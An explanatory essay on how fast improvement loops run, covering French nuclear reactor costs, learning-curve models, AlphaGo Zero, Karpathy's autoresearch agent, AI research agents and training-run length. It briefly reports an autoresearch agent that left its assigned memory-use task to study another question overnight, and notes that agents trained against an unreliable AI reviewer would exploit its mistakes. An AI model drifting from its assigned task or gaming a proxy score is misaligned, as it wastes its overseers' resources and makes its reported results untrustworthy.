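France's national utility, EDF, changed its reactor design only when it ordered a new series, so it had only a handful of chances to do so across 58 reactors. It also had to choose each design before it knew how the last one had turned out. The first reactor, at Fessenheim, joined the grid in 1977 after taking two years longer to build than planned. By then EDF was already building the next two series and starting on the larger P4.

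Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, explains that EDF expected bigger reactors to cost less per kilowatt. Bigger components did save money, but more complicated building sites, longer construction and faults in the new designs outweighed the savings. Besides lower costs, EDF wanted more output from each reactor, manufacturers wanted to replace American parts with French ones, and the state research agency wanted a reactor of its own. That reactor, the N4, took the longest to build and cost the most. France exported nine reactors, all of the original 900-megawatt type. Grubler thinks safety improvements explain little of the rise in cost. Some of the delay was deliberate. After 1981 France had too much capacity on order, so it stretched out construction to keep its skilled workforce.

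Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, calls this a case of "negative learning by doing". He estimates that the cost per kilowatt rose by a factor of 2.5, or nearly three with the N4 reactors. He had no figures for individual reactors, so he inferred their costs from EDF's total spending each year and the usual pattern of spending during construction.

In 2012, France's national audit office published better data on construction costs. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) used these data in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* to re-estimate the increase, which they put at a factor of about 1.5 between the first and last reactors. This estimate deserves more weight than Grubler's because it needed less guesswork about individual reactors. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also found that costs fell with experience as long as EDF kept building reactors of the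 same size and type, which suggests that French builders did learn but lost the benefit each time the design changed.

Economists compare records like these using a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time total production doubles. Solar capacity doubled nearly six times between 2010, when it was about 40 GW, and 2025. The 88% fall in cost over that period gives a learning rate of about 30%. France's growth from one reactor to 58 also took nearly six doublings. French costs rose by an average of about 20% with each doubling on Grubler's figures, and by about 7% on Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's.

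The French programme also shows that a slow loop gives outsiders more time to notice problems only if they can see the results. Costs rose during the programme, which lasted almost 30 years, but Grubler found that the raw cost figures became public only in 2000, after EDF had finished the last reactor. He published his own analysis nine years later.

It is uncertain how far the French experience applies elsewhere. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* points out that the main studies of rising costs deal almost entirely with the United States and France, and cover less than a third of the reactors built worldwide between 1960 and 2010. France's current plan relies on repetition. ITIF's *Lessons From France's Nuclear Program* (2025) describes a proposal for six reactors of one new design, with an option for eight more. Even if all 14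 were built, the cumulative number of reactors of that design would double fewer than four times.

### Do smaller units always learn faster?

In *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020) looked for the same pattern across many energy technologies, including power plants, vehicles and household devices. They measured the size of one unit by its capacity in megawatts or its price in dollars, which are closely correlated. Each technology was one data point, and the published statistics imply samples of about 30 technologies for learning rates and 35 for speed of spread.

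Technologies with smaller units had higher learning rates, and unit size accounted for 33% of the variation between technologies. The usual learning rate combines savings from experience with savings from building each unit larger, so Wilson and colleagues also calculated a rate based on the number of units, with the effect of larger units removed. Size again accounted for 33% of the variation, though this sample was about half as large. They measured how fast a technology spread by the number of years it took to grow from 1% to 50% of its market. Technologies with cheaper units spread faster, but price explained only 22% of the differences. Cars are small compared with power plants, but they spread slowly because they needed new roads and changed how people lived.

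These correlations leave most of the variation unexplained, and they do not show that making a unit smaller will make it improve faster. Small products can be made in factories, where conditions vary less than on a building site. They are also often easier to standardise, and regulators rarely examine each solar panel as closely as they examine a reactor. Any of these differences could raise the learning rate. Some of these factors were fairly steady in France, which had stable regulations and ordered reactors in standard batches, but costs still rose. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's finding that costs fell within each reactor type suggests that standardisation helped.

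Solar power relied on large factories as well as small units. Wilson and colleagues cite a study that attributes over a third of the fall in panel costs from 2001 to 2012 to growth in factory size. Another study found that larger plants accounted for almost three quarters of the fall in the cost of US coal power between 1908 and 1970. Large units can therefore keep getting cheaper for decades, as long as the savings from size exceed the cost of the extra complexity.

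The size of the unit can matter more than the size of the project. Wilson and colleagues found in data on 350 electricity projects that larger nuclear, hydroelectric and coal or gas plants tended to run further over budget, while larger solar and wind farms tended to run less over budget. A large solar farm repeats the same small job thousands of times, so its builders can correct a mistake in the first row before they reach the last.

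Comparing solar panels with the rest of a solar installation avoids some of the differences between solar and nuclear power. *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* (Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues, 2025) covers five decades of improvements to panels and to everything else an installation needs, such as mounting frames, wiring, labour and permits. Factories mass-produce panels, while installers adapt much of the rest to each site. Panel costs fell steadily, and the other costs fell more modestly. Sunlight, customers and much of the government support were the same for both, so they cannot easily explain the difference. However, panel makers also had the advantage of being able to borrow methods from the computer chip industry.

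### How links between parts slow improvement

One explanation for these differences is that changing one part of a complex design often disrupts others. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues modeled this idea mathematically in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009; final version published 2011). The model treats a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost. A component can be a physical part or a production step, such as moving a box across a room by forklift. Each component is linked to the others it affects when it changes.

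An attempt to improve the design has four steps:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find every component that depends on it, including itself.
3. Give each of these a new random cost.
4. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than before. Otherwise, go back to the old ones.

The simplest case is a single component for which each attempt gives a new cost drawn at random, uniformly between 0 and 1. If the present cost is 0.1, one attempt in ten will give a lower cost, and on average a success halves it to 0.05. Then only one attempt in 20 succeeds. Each further success also halves the cost on average, but takes about twice as many attempts as the last. The average cost after t attempts is exactly 1 / (1 + t), which is 0.1 after nine attempts and 0.01 after 99.

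Links make success much rarer. If every change affects four components, all four get new random costs and their sum has to fall. Once that sum is a tenth of what it was, the chance that a random set of four will beat it is 10,000 times smaller, because each of the four has to be about ten times cheaper. Over many attempts, average cost follows a power law:

cost ∝ attempts^(−α), where α = 1 / (difficulty × design complexity)

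The exponent α measures how steeply cost falls as attempts multiply. Difficulty describes how rare cheap versions of a single component are. At a difficulty of 1, a tenth of random versions cost less than a tenth of the maximum, and at a difficulty of 2, a hundredth do. If every component affects the same number of components, counting itself, that number is the design complexity. The table assumes a difficulty of 1.

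| Design complexity | Cost after 10 times the attempts | Cost after 100 times the attempts | Attempts needed to cut cost to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 10 times as many |
| 2 | 32% | 10% | 100 times as many |
| 4 | 56% | 32% | 10,000 times as many |

If difficulty times complexity equals 3, cost falls by about 20% with each doubling, a common learning rate in industry. The total number of components does not affect the exponent. A design with 30 components takes longer to settle into the power law than one with 10, but then improves at the same rate if it has the same number of links per component. Wilson and colleagues found that more expensive devices contain more parts, but this does not test the model because they counted parts, not links.

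A power law like this one also describes the fitness of Lenski's bacteria, whose progress slowed because they went through the same number of generations every day. Solar manufacturers avoided this slowdown by making more panels each year. Between 2010 and 2025, solar capacity grew by about 31% a year, which was enough for the cost of solar farms to fall by about 13% a year. Cheaper panels attracted more buyers, and the extra production made panels cheaper still. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* finds that many technologies besides computers improve exponentially over time. But exponential growth in production has to end. If the world kept adding 500 GW of solar capacity a year, total capacity would take about five years to double and nearly ten to double again, compared with an average of two and a half years per doubling since 2010.

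### What the model leaves out

McNerney and colleagues' model cannot reproduce the rising costs of French reactors, because it rejects every change that raises cost. EDF could not do this, because it learned what a design cost years after choosing it, when the next series was already under construction. It also accepted some changes for reasons other than cost. A builder that cannot reject bad changes in time may get worse results with experience, even if the product is simple.

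The model also assumes that attempts are blind. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better by using science and past designs, and that real engineers often change the links as well as the components. Attempts are also hard to count, so most studies use total production instead, although most of the billion panels made in a year are copies rather than experiments.

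A test would require engineers to map the links between components in many technologies and compare each map with the technology's cost record. Differences in difficulty would make the comparison less clear, since nobody has a good way to measure difficulty separately. Jessika Trancik, one of the model's creators, told MIT News that the model was most useful for comparing technologies with similar components but different links. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) presents a later model in which links between components also affect the rate of improvement, but that prediction still needed testing against independent measurements of the links.

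If the model is right, removing links lets engineers speed up a loop without running more trials. Koen Frenken, an economist who was not involved in the work, suggested to MIT News that companies should spend research money on simplifying existing technologies as well as inventing new ones. According to ITIF, one lesson French engineers drew from Flamanville was to make reactors easier to build, with fewer and simpler components.

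### Bottlenecks: long pauses and large steps

In most real designs, some components are linked to more components than others are. A component can improve through an attempt that starts with it or with another component that affects it. Its long-run rate of improvement depends on its easiest route, which is the one that changes the fewest components at once. The component whose easiest route changes the most components becomes the bottleneck. Its cost remains high while the others become cheap, so it determines the long-run rate for the whole design.

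McNerney and colleagues simulated three seven-component designs 50,000 times each. In one design, four components were equally slow to improve, and improving any of them meant changing at least two components together. Total cost fell fairly steadily because a drop in the cost of one of the four had only a limited effect on it. Another design had a single bottleneck, which could be improved only by changing at least four components together, while no other component required changing more than two. Its cost stayed almost flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly.

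The arithmetic explains why the steps are so large. Suppose the bottleneck accounts for nearly all the cost, and difficulty is 1. A successful attempt cuts the bottleneck's cost to a fifth on average. The three other components in the attempt become more expensive at first, but easier attempts soon bring their costs back down. If total cost then settles at a fifth of its old level, the next success is 5^4, or 625, times less likely on each attempt.

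The average over all 50,000 runs still follows a smooth power law, much as average fitness across Lenski's twelve populations rose smoothly while each one rose in steps. Progress across an industry with many competing designs might also look smooth, even though each design improves in jumps separated by pauses.

Many fast trials therefore do not guarantee smooth progress. If a team runs ten times as many trials a day, the pauses between drops last a tenth as long, but the drops are just as large. Outsiders then have less time to respond before the next drop. Progress would be smoother if several components improved equally slowly, even with fewer trials.

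Outsiders also cannot rule out a bottleneck just because cost has fallen smoothly for a while. After a large drop, the components that are next slowest to improve briefly make up more of the total cost, which falls more steadily as they improve. Then the bottleneck dominates the total again, and the decline pauses.

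## AlphaGo Zero and autoresearch: loops without a person in them

In McNerney and colleagues' model, a designer makes a random change, keeps it if the total cost falls and otherwise undoes it. Software can run a loop like this without a person if it can make the change, test it and read the score. AlphaGo Zero, a program that the AI company DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, improved by playing against itself. Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, lets an AI agent improve the code that trains a language model. Both loops complete a cycle in minutes. AlphaGo Zero's score directly measured what DeepMind wanted, which was winning at Go, but autoresearch relies on a proxy score.

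### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a neural network that takes a Go position and produces two outputs: a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The network started with random settings, so its first games consisted of random moves. Training then repeated four steps:

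1. **Search.** Before each move, the program used the network to explore 1,600 continuations, which took about 0.4 seconds. The moves it explored most were usually better than the network's first guess.
2. **Play.** The program played both sides until the game ended, and the rules determined the winner.
3. **Learn.** The training software adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the winner more accurately.
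4. **Compare.** The new network played 400 games against the best version so far and replaced it if it won more than 55% of them. The best version then played the next 25,000 practice games.

The gains from this loop compound, because a better network makes the search stronger, and a stronger search gives the network better moves to learn from. The 55% threshold protects against luck, since a player only as strong as its opponent would pass it about one time in 50.

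AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games, or 19 a second. A 200-move game at 0.4 seconds per move takes 80 seconds, so about 1,500 games must have been in progress at any moment. Dividing the games into batches of 25,000 gives 196 cycles of 22 minutes each. Lenski's bacteria take a month to go through 196 generations.

### From random moves to champion level in 36 hours

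After three hours AlphaGo Zero played like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones. After 19 hours it had learned the fundamentals. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, an earlier version that had taken several months to train and had beaten Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles. At 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none.

Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. They compared the versions on the Elo scale, where a player rated 200 points above another wins about 75% of the games between them.

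| Version | Best-known result | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat the European champion, October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 5,185 |

According to Silver and colleagues, the program's rating rose smoothly throughout training. But it went from beginner to champion in 33 hours, so the rise could have looked abrupt to someone who tested it once a week. They could have seen it make random moves in one test and found it stronger than the program that had beaten Lee Sedol in the next. Outsiders could examine the rating curve only after Google DeepMind (2017) announced the result that October.

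AlphaGo Zero's gains also shrank as training went on. In its first 36 hours it went from random play to the level of AlphaGo Lee, which was rated about 3,700 on DeepMind's chart. That added well over 1,800 points, because a random player is far weaker than Crazy Stone, an older program rated about 1,900. The 40-day run finished about 1,450 points above AlphaGo Lee. Spread over all 40 days, that gain averages roughly 40 points a day.

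An examiner could easily have misjudged AlphaGo Zero during training. Human players learn early about ladders, a pattern of captures that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only late in training. Silver and colleagues also trained a network to imitate human experts. It predicted professional moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day, so a score for resemblance to experts would have ranked the weaker player higher.

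People still ran the slow outer loop, choosing the learning method, the network and the stopping point. Nobody had to choose a move during the three days of training, but DeepMind took two years to get from AlphaGo Fan to the announcement of AlphaGo Zero. In a controlled comparison, replacing the old network design with a newer type added over 600 Elo points, and combining two separate networks into one added about 600 more.

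### What made Go suitable

Go has exact rules, so a computer can simulate every consequence of a move. Simulated games are also fast and can run in parallel. If each game had taken an hour and only one could run at a time, AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million practice games would have taken 559 years. Every finished game also has a winner, so the program never had to rely on subjective judgments of how well it played.

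Even in Go, the designers had to remove some ambiguity from the scoring. Human scoring depends on players settling who owns each area before they stop, which a beginner program may not do. Silver and colleagues therefore used rules that give a definite score for any final position.

The method also worked for other games with these features. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, a more general program that started from random play and within 24 hours reached a superhuman level in chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. But the Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* points out that both players in Go can see everything relevant, while most practical problems are messier and harder to simulate.

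### Five-minute experiments on training code

Training a language model can be a similar game, since a computer can run the code and measure how well the resulting model predicts text. Autoresearch gives an AI agent one file of training code to edit. The agent changes something, trains a small model for five minutes, reads one score, and keeps the change or restores the old code. People write the agent's instructions, and the data and scoring method stay fixed. adlrocha's *Auto-research* puts the rate at 12 experiments an hour, or about a hundred overnight.

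The score is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of validation text, which it has not trained on. Better predictions need fewer bits, so a lower score is better. Like the DNA forecast for a newborn calf, the score is a proxy, here for the quality of a larger model after full training. In one overnight session in March 2026, the score fell from 0.998 to 0.970, an improvement of 2.8%.

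Garry's List's *karpathy just turned one gpu into a research lab* describes two early runs, one that kept 15 changes from 83 experiments and one that kept 29 from 276. In the best-known run, the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, according to Fortune (2026). The model had 12 layers, the successive stages in which a language model processes text.

Those numbers do not quite fit a single sequence of five-minute runs. At most 576 runs fit in two days, and 700 would take over 58 hours even without startup time. Either the whole process lasted closer to two and a half days, or some experiments stopped early or ran at the same time. Analytics Vidhya's *Karpathy’s Autoresearch* (2026) reports 110 changes in 12 hours. At that pace, 700 would take just over three days.

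Running experiments in parallel takes extra computation. In one test, an agent with 16 graphics processors (GPUs) took an eighth as long as an agent with one GPU to reach the same result, so it used twice as much computation. An agent with one GPU can learn from each result before it chooses the next experiment.

Critics said, in Fortune and elsewhere, that this was AutoML, older software that searches automatically for good training settings. Karpathy answered that the agent learns as it goes and can rewrite any part of the code. Most of its early changes, however, were adjustments to settings. It could have added new components to the model earlier, but it did so only in a later round, after Karpathy told it to look for ideas in a related project. Some of these components helped.

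### The 11% saving on a larger model

Karpathy applied the roughly 20 changes to a 24-layer model in nanochat, his project for training small language models cheaply. The project's main measure is how long eight GPUs take to train a model that matches GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, on a combined score from 22 tests. Training the original GPT-2 took 168 hours. nanochat's *Leaderboard* records how the time fell in 2026.

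| Date | Main change | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | First record | 3.04 hours |
| 2 February | Less precise but faster arithmetic | 2.91 hours |
| 5 February | More text processed before each adjustment | 2.76 hours |
| 3 March | Different training text | 2.02 hours |
| 9 March | Changes from autoresearch | 1.80 hours |

Training time fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. About three quarters of the saving came from training on 8% less text, and the rest from faster processing. The saving is unlikely to be luck. Before the changes, Karpathy trained the same model seven times and got test scores from 0.251 to 0.268, averaging 0.257. GPT-2's score is also 0.257, and only four of the seven runs beat it. After the changes, five runs averaged 0.269, despite the shorter training.

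The new training text cut the time by 27%, a much larger saving. Karpathy had tried other datasets many times without success before a contributor found the one that worked. The released version of autoresearch could not have found it, because its agent is not allowed to change the data. A closed loop can search quickly, but only among the changes its designers allow.

The search also used a lot of computing. If all 700 experiments ran for five minutes on the same eight GPUs, it would take about 265 of the larger runs to save as much computing time as the search used. That isn't worthwhile for someone who trains one small model, but it is if the changes also speed up runs that need much more computing.

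### Luck, overfitting and changes that do not replicate

AlphaGo Zero played 400 games before it replaced its best network, but autoresearch normally judges a change from a single run. Suppose no change had any effect and the scores varied only by chance. The loop would still keep a change whenever its score was the best so far. After one starting run, the chance of a new best is 1/2 for the first experiment, 1/3 for the next and so on. These chances add up to about six over 700 experiments, so the loop would keep about six useless changes on average.

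The agent kept about 20 changes, so luck could explain some of them but not all. For the runs of 83 and 276 experiments, the same calculation gives four and five changes kept by luck, well below the actual 15 and 29. In practice many changes make the model worse, which leaves fewer chances for a useless one to be kept by luck.

When Karpathy started a new session with improvements from an earlier one, some failed to replicate. A different way of increasing the learning rate at the start of training no longer helped, and neither did a particular random seed, the number that determines the model's random starting settings. A seed can improve a score only by luck, but the loop can't detect this without repeating the run.

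If the agent tests hundreds of changes on the same validation text, it may select changes that suit that text and do little for other text. Repeating runs does not solve this problem, called overfitting to a proxy score, because it can happen even if every measurement is perfectly precise. One reader asked Karpathy whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set. The usual safeguard is to keep a separate test set and look at it rarely.

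The 24-layer result provided some of this protection because it used a different set of tests and a larger model. It also showed why one score may not be enough. The 22-test score was comfortably above the target, which suggested that Karpathy could shorten training further. But the score on validation text was only 0.06% better than the previous record, so he didn't shorten it any more.

A bad change wastes little time when the agent can restore the old file five minutes later, but a bad direction can waste much more. The chip company Cerebras gives an example in *how to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating*. Its engineers left an agent to reduce a model's memory use overnight and found in the morning that it had spent 12 hours studying a different question. Checking every hour would have limited the wasted computing to about an hour.

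### When small experiments predict large ones

gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) comments that improvements on small models usually disappear on larger ones. The record for 5 February shows how this can happen. Karpathy had chosen the batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment, using a 12-layer model. Half a million tokens, or word fragments, worked well there, but a 26-layer model did better with a million. He replaced the fixed number with a formula that sets the batch size for any depth.

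A five-minute limit can also favour changes that help early and hurt later. Suppose two versions of the training code have these losses after t minutes, where lower is better:

- Version A: 3.0 + 1.0/√t
- Version B: 2.9 + 1.3/√t

After five minutes A is ahead, at 3.45 against B's 3.48. They are level after nine minutes, and after 108 minutes, about the length of the record run, B is ahead at 3.03 against 3.10. The loop would reject B before its advantage appeared. To avoid this, researchers can fit a curve to the scores during training and extrapolate it, or occasionally train rejected versions for longer.

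The hardware matters for the same reason. As adlrocha notes, the agent finds the best code for a five-minute run on one particular machine. A machine twice as fast would process twice as much text in that time, so a different change might work best.

Testing several sizes gives better evidence than testing one. If a change saves 8% of training time at 12 layers, 6% at 18 and 4% at 24, it may save nothing in a much larger model. If it saves 8% at all three sizes, a developer has more reason to expect a saving in the larger model too. This is why nanochat accepts only changes that work at every depth.

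The step from 12 to 24 layers was small. Both models trained on eight GPUs, one for about five minutes and the other for about two hours, so the larger run used roughly 24 times as much computation. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation, but those forecasts were for a known training method. Predicting which of two methods will be better at a larger scale is a different problem, and a full-scale training run is too expensive to repeat for each of 20 candidate changes.

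### When speed itself is the score

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a related task in which the model has to make AI training code run faster. It reports a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. Speed is the intended result, so the score is less of a proxy, as long as the faster code still trains an equally good model. But Anthropic designed the task, ran it and reported the results itself.

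The score rose about 17-fold in 11 months, or just over four doublings, but the time saved grew much less. If the original code took an hour, a 3-fold speedup would save 40 minutes, and a 52-fold speedup would save only 19 more. In the 32-hour research cycle described earlier, where the run took 24 hours, a 3-fold speedup would shorten the cycle to 16 hours and a 52-fold speedup to eight and a half, so the 17-fold rise in the score would not quite double the number of cycles in a given time. Researchers could instead use the faster code to train on far more text in the same time.

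The result also depends on how inefficient the original code was. A 52-fold speedup on one task does not mean that a company's main training code, which engineers have already worked to improve, could be sped up as much. On Karpathy's code, the agent's changes saved 11%.

Public contests make it easier to compare agents with people on code that people have already improved. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants try to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, values such contests because they show how much people achieved over time. Prime Intellect, an AI company, let agents work on a version that counts training steps rather than time and allows only certain changes, mainly to the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model). After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours, the best agent needed 2,930 steps, 2%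 fewer than the human record of 2,990.

In a broader test, backlist's *NanoGPT-Bench*, coding agents recovered only 9.3% of the progress people had made over months of work, and they did so mostly by adjusting settings. This is compatible with the earlier result, because an agent can beat a record by trying thousands of combinations of known methods without being able to find most of those methods itself.

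### Research questions without a score

Many research questions have no number for an agent to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two such questions, taken from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how to describe and control a language model's personas, and the other was how to detect that data in a table no longer resembles the data a model is used to. The papers were not public, so the agents could not look up the answers.

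The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate GPU budget. The original authors then reviewed both papers as conference reviewers would and rejected them, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Before the test, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

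The agents' judgement was much weaker. They started with ideas similar to the original authors' but dropped them after small tests, some on examples the agents had made up. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Neither agent spent half of its model budget. One tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no useful signal existed there. The reviewer called this conclusion a "huge leap".

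The agents did have a kind of score, because they could send drafts to a reviewing AI agent and to outside AI reviewing tools. The reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the same faults as the human experts. But the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims, although they needed to redesign the experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool.

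A reliable AI reviewer could in principle supply the score a closed loop needs, and developers could train agents to satisfy it. Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether their reviewing agent was reliable, because it reviewed only bad papers and might have rejected good ones too. Agents trained against an unreliable reviewer would learn to exploit its mistakes.

Human review also gives noisy scores. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted. Reporting only that success would make the system look much better than it is. Kirgis and colleagues avoided this problem by grading every main run. However, their graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their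 own approach.

Two papers are a small sample. A repeat on one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced similar failures, so the first setup was probably not the only cause. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. They also leave open how much of AI development requires open-ended research. If most AI development consists of improving measurable results, agents could speed it up considerably while still failing this test.

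## Frontier training runs: a cycle of months

Autoresearch can test a change to training code in five minutes, but users benefit only after a developer has used the change to train a full-sized model. This takes months for frontier models, the most capable of their time. AI systems now do a growing share of the work in this longer cycle. They may shorten it or only let researchers run more experiments in each cycle.

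### Loops inside a laboratory

An AI laboratory runs several feedback loops at once. In the fastest loop, researchers train small models for minutes or days to compare ideas. Every so often they combine the ideas that worked and train a large model from scratch, starting with random parameters. This full training run produces a base model, which engineers train further on examples of good answers and on problems with checkable solutions before they test and release it.

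OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the work needed before an improvement reaches a main model. Researchers design it, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add it to a core training run. A failure at any stage can delay the whole loop.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing in 2024 for final training runs, and the other 90% for experiments and other training that did not directly shape a released model.

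Engineers can further train the same base model several times, so a new release does not always require a new run from scratch. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and began rolling out GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The releases were at most about two months apart, while a typical full training run took about three months in early 2025.

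Even two releases with new base models could be less than one cycle apart, because projects overlap. If two teams each need a year to turn an idea into a finished model, and they start six months apart, the company can release a model every six months, though each idea still takes a year to reach users.

### Why training runs have a best length

Full training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, examined 38 large language models released since 2020, each among the five largest of its time. Their training runs lengthened by about 40% a year, doubling in length roughly every two years. A longer run lets a developer use more computation without buying more chips, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer runs.

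This growth has a limit, because chips and training methods improve while a run is under way. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, imagine a developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed date and has to choose chips and methods on the day the run starts. Starting early gives more time for training, while starting late gives better tools. If the tools improve at a continuous rate g per year, a run of L years that ends at time T provides

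effective computation ∝ L × e^(g(T − L))

Waiting one more day to start shortens a run of L years by a fraction 1/(365L) and makes each remaining day more productive by a fraction g/365, where g is the yearly growth rate of productivity. The loss and the gain are equal when L = 1/g, so this is the best length.

Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing each year. The combined rate is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, so the best length for a training run is 1/1.40 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Uncertainty in these trends gives a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI expects runs to reach this length around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029.

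The formula also shows how much a developer loses with a run of a different length.

| Length of run | Effective computation, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

Developers have little reason to train for the full 8.6 months, because a six-month run yields only 6% less effective computation and leaves another two and a half months for experiments beforehand.

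The faster progress is, the shorter the best length for a training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite a higher estimate of progress, in which all improvements to methods combined produce a tenfold gain each year. At that rate, the best length is 4.6 months. By the same reasoning, developers should shorten their training runs if AI systems speed up research.

Growing budgets could also shorten runs, because a developer who waits to start has more money to spend. Using their 2022 estimates, Sevilla and colleagues found that the best run length was 1.2 years when they considered only better chips and methods, and 6.5 months when they included growing budgets. Epoch AI leaves budgets out of its newer calculation because developers can add chips during a run instead of waiting for more money before they start.

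### How developers choose in practice

Past training runs have mostly stayed within these limits, but developers do not seem to have chosen run lengths this way. Across 95 runs with enough data to check, the chips were on average two and a half years out of date, so they delivered about half as much computing per dollar as the best available. Longer runs did not use worse chips than shorter ones from the same year, although the model predicts they would.

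One reason is that new chips come out every one or two years, so a developer who waits a month usually gets the same chip. Developers also keep their chips after a run ends, which makes a late purchase less wasteful than the model assumes. If they could rent any number of chips for any length of time, the best strategy in the model would be to wait until the last moment and finish almost instantly. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that their reasoning does not apply to rented chips when the run needs only a small part of the available supply.

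The longest of the 95 runs lasted six months, which exceeded the strictest version of the limit, 5.4 months, but none of the others. In practice, developers probably weigh what the model still gains from training against the customers they may lose to a competitor who releases first. Hardware failures also discourage long runs. Sevilla and colleagues mention that Meta could not train its OPT model for more than a day or two at a time, because engineers had to keep finding and fixing faults by hand.

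The limit is therefore a plausible upper bound, but it doesn't describe well how companies decide how long to train. The date when runs might reach it also depends on the assumed starting point. If frontier runs took three months in March 2025 and grow 1.4-fold a year, they will reach 8.6 months in spring 2028, a year later than Epoch AI's central estimate.

### If AI did the research, would retraining slow it down?

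If AI systems took over all AI research, better systems would produce their successors sooner, but training each successor would still take time. Tom Davidson, whose forecasting model appeared earlier, examines this delay in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which he describes as a rough research note.

Davidson measures acceleration by how many times the efficiency of AI software must double before the pace of progress doubles. When he leaves out retraining, his best guess is about five, though it could be as low as two or higher than ten.

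With retraining, each cycle consists of improving the software and then training a new model with it. To double the pace, developers have to halve the time each step takes. Five doublings of software efficiency halve the research time, and a sixth lets developers train an equally capable model with half as much computation, which halves the training time. Doubling the pace therefore takes six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

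If research takes 12 months and training takes three, for example, the cycle lasts 15 months. After five doublings, research takes six months and the cycle takes nine. A sixth doubling cuts training to a month and a half and the cycle to seven and a half months, half its original length. Retraining matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If one doubling were enough to double the pace of research, retraining would mean that halving the cycle took two.

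Davidson also built a spreadsheet model, which gives a much longer delay. The model starts just after a 100-day training run has produced an AI system that can do all AI research. In the version without retraining, all the computers work on research and every improvement takes effect immediately. In the version with retraining, half the computers do research while the other half keep training the AI with the latest methods. The model runs until capability becomes infinite, though real progress would reach some limit before then.

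| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining after a 100-day run | Retraining after a 30-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Most of the delay comes from the AI's original training, which used older methods. After 60 days in the model, each new unit of computation adds four times as much effective training as at the start, but the total has grown only 1.6-fold because the original 100 days of training still make up most of it. If the original run lasts 30 days instead, new training outweighs the old sooner.

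Another part of the delay comes from giving half the computers to training. Halving the research effort would turn five months into ten even if improvements took effect instantly. With 30-day runs, the halving could account for the whole delay, so the table overstates how much of the slowdown comes from waiting for training.

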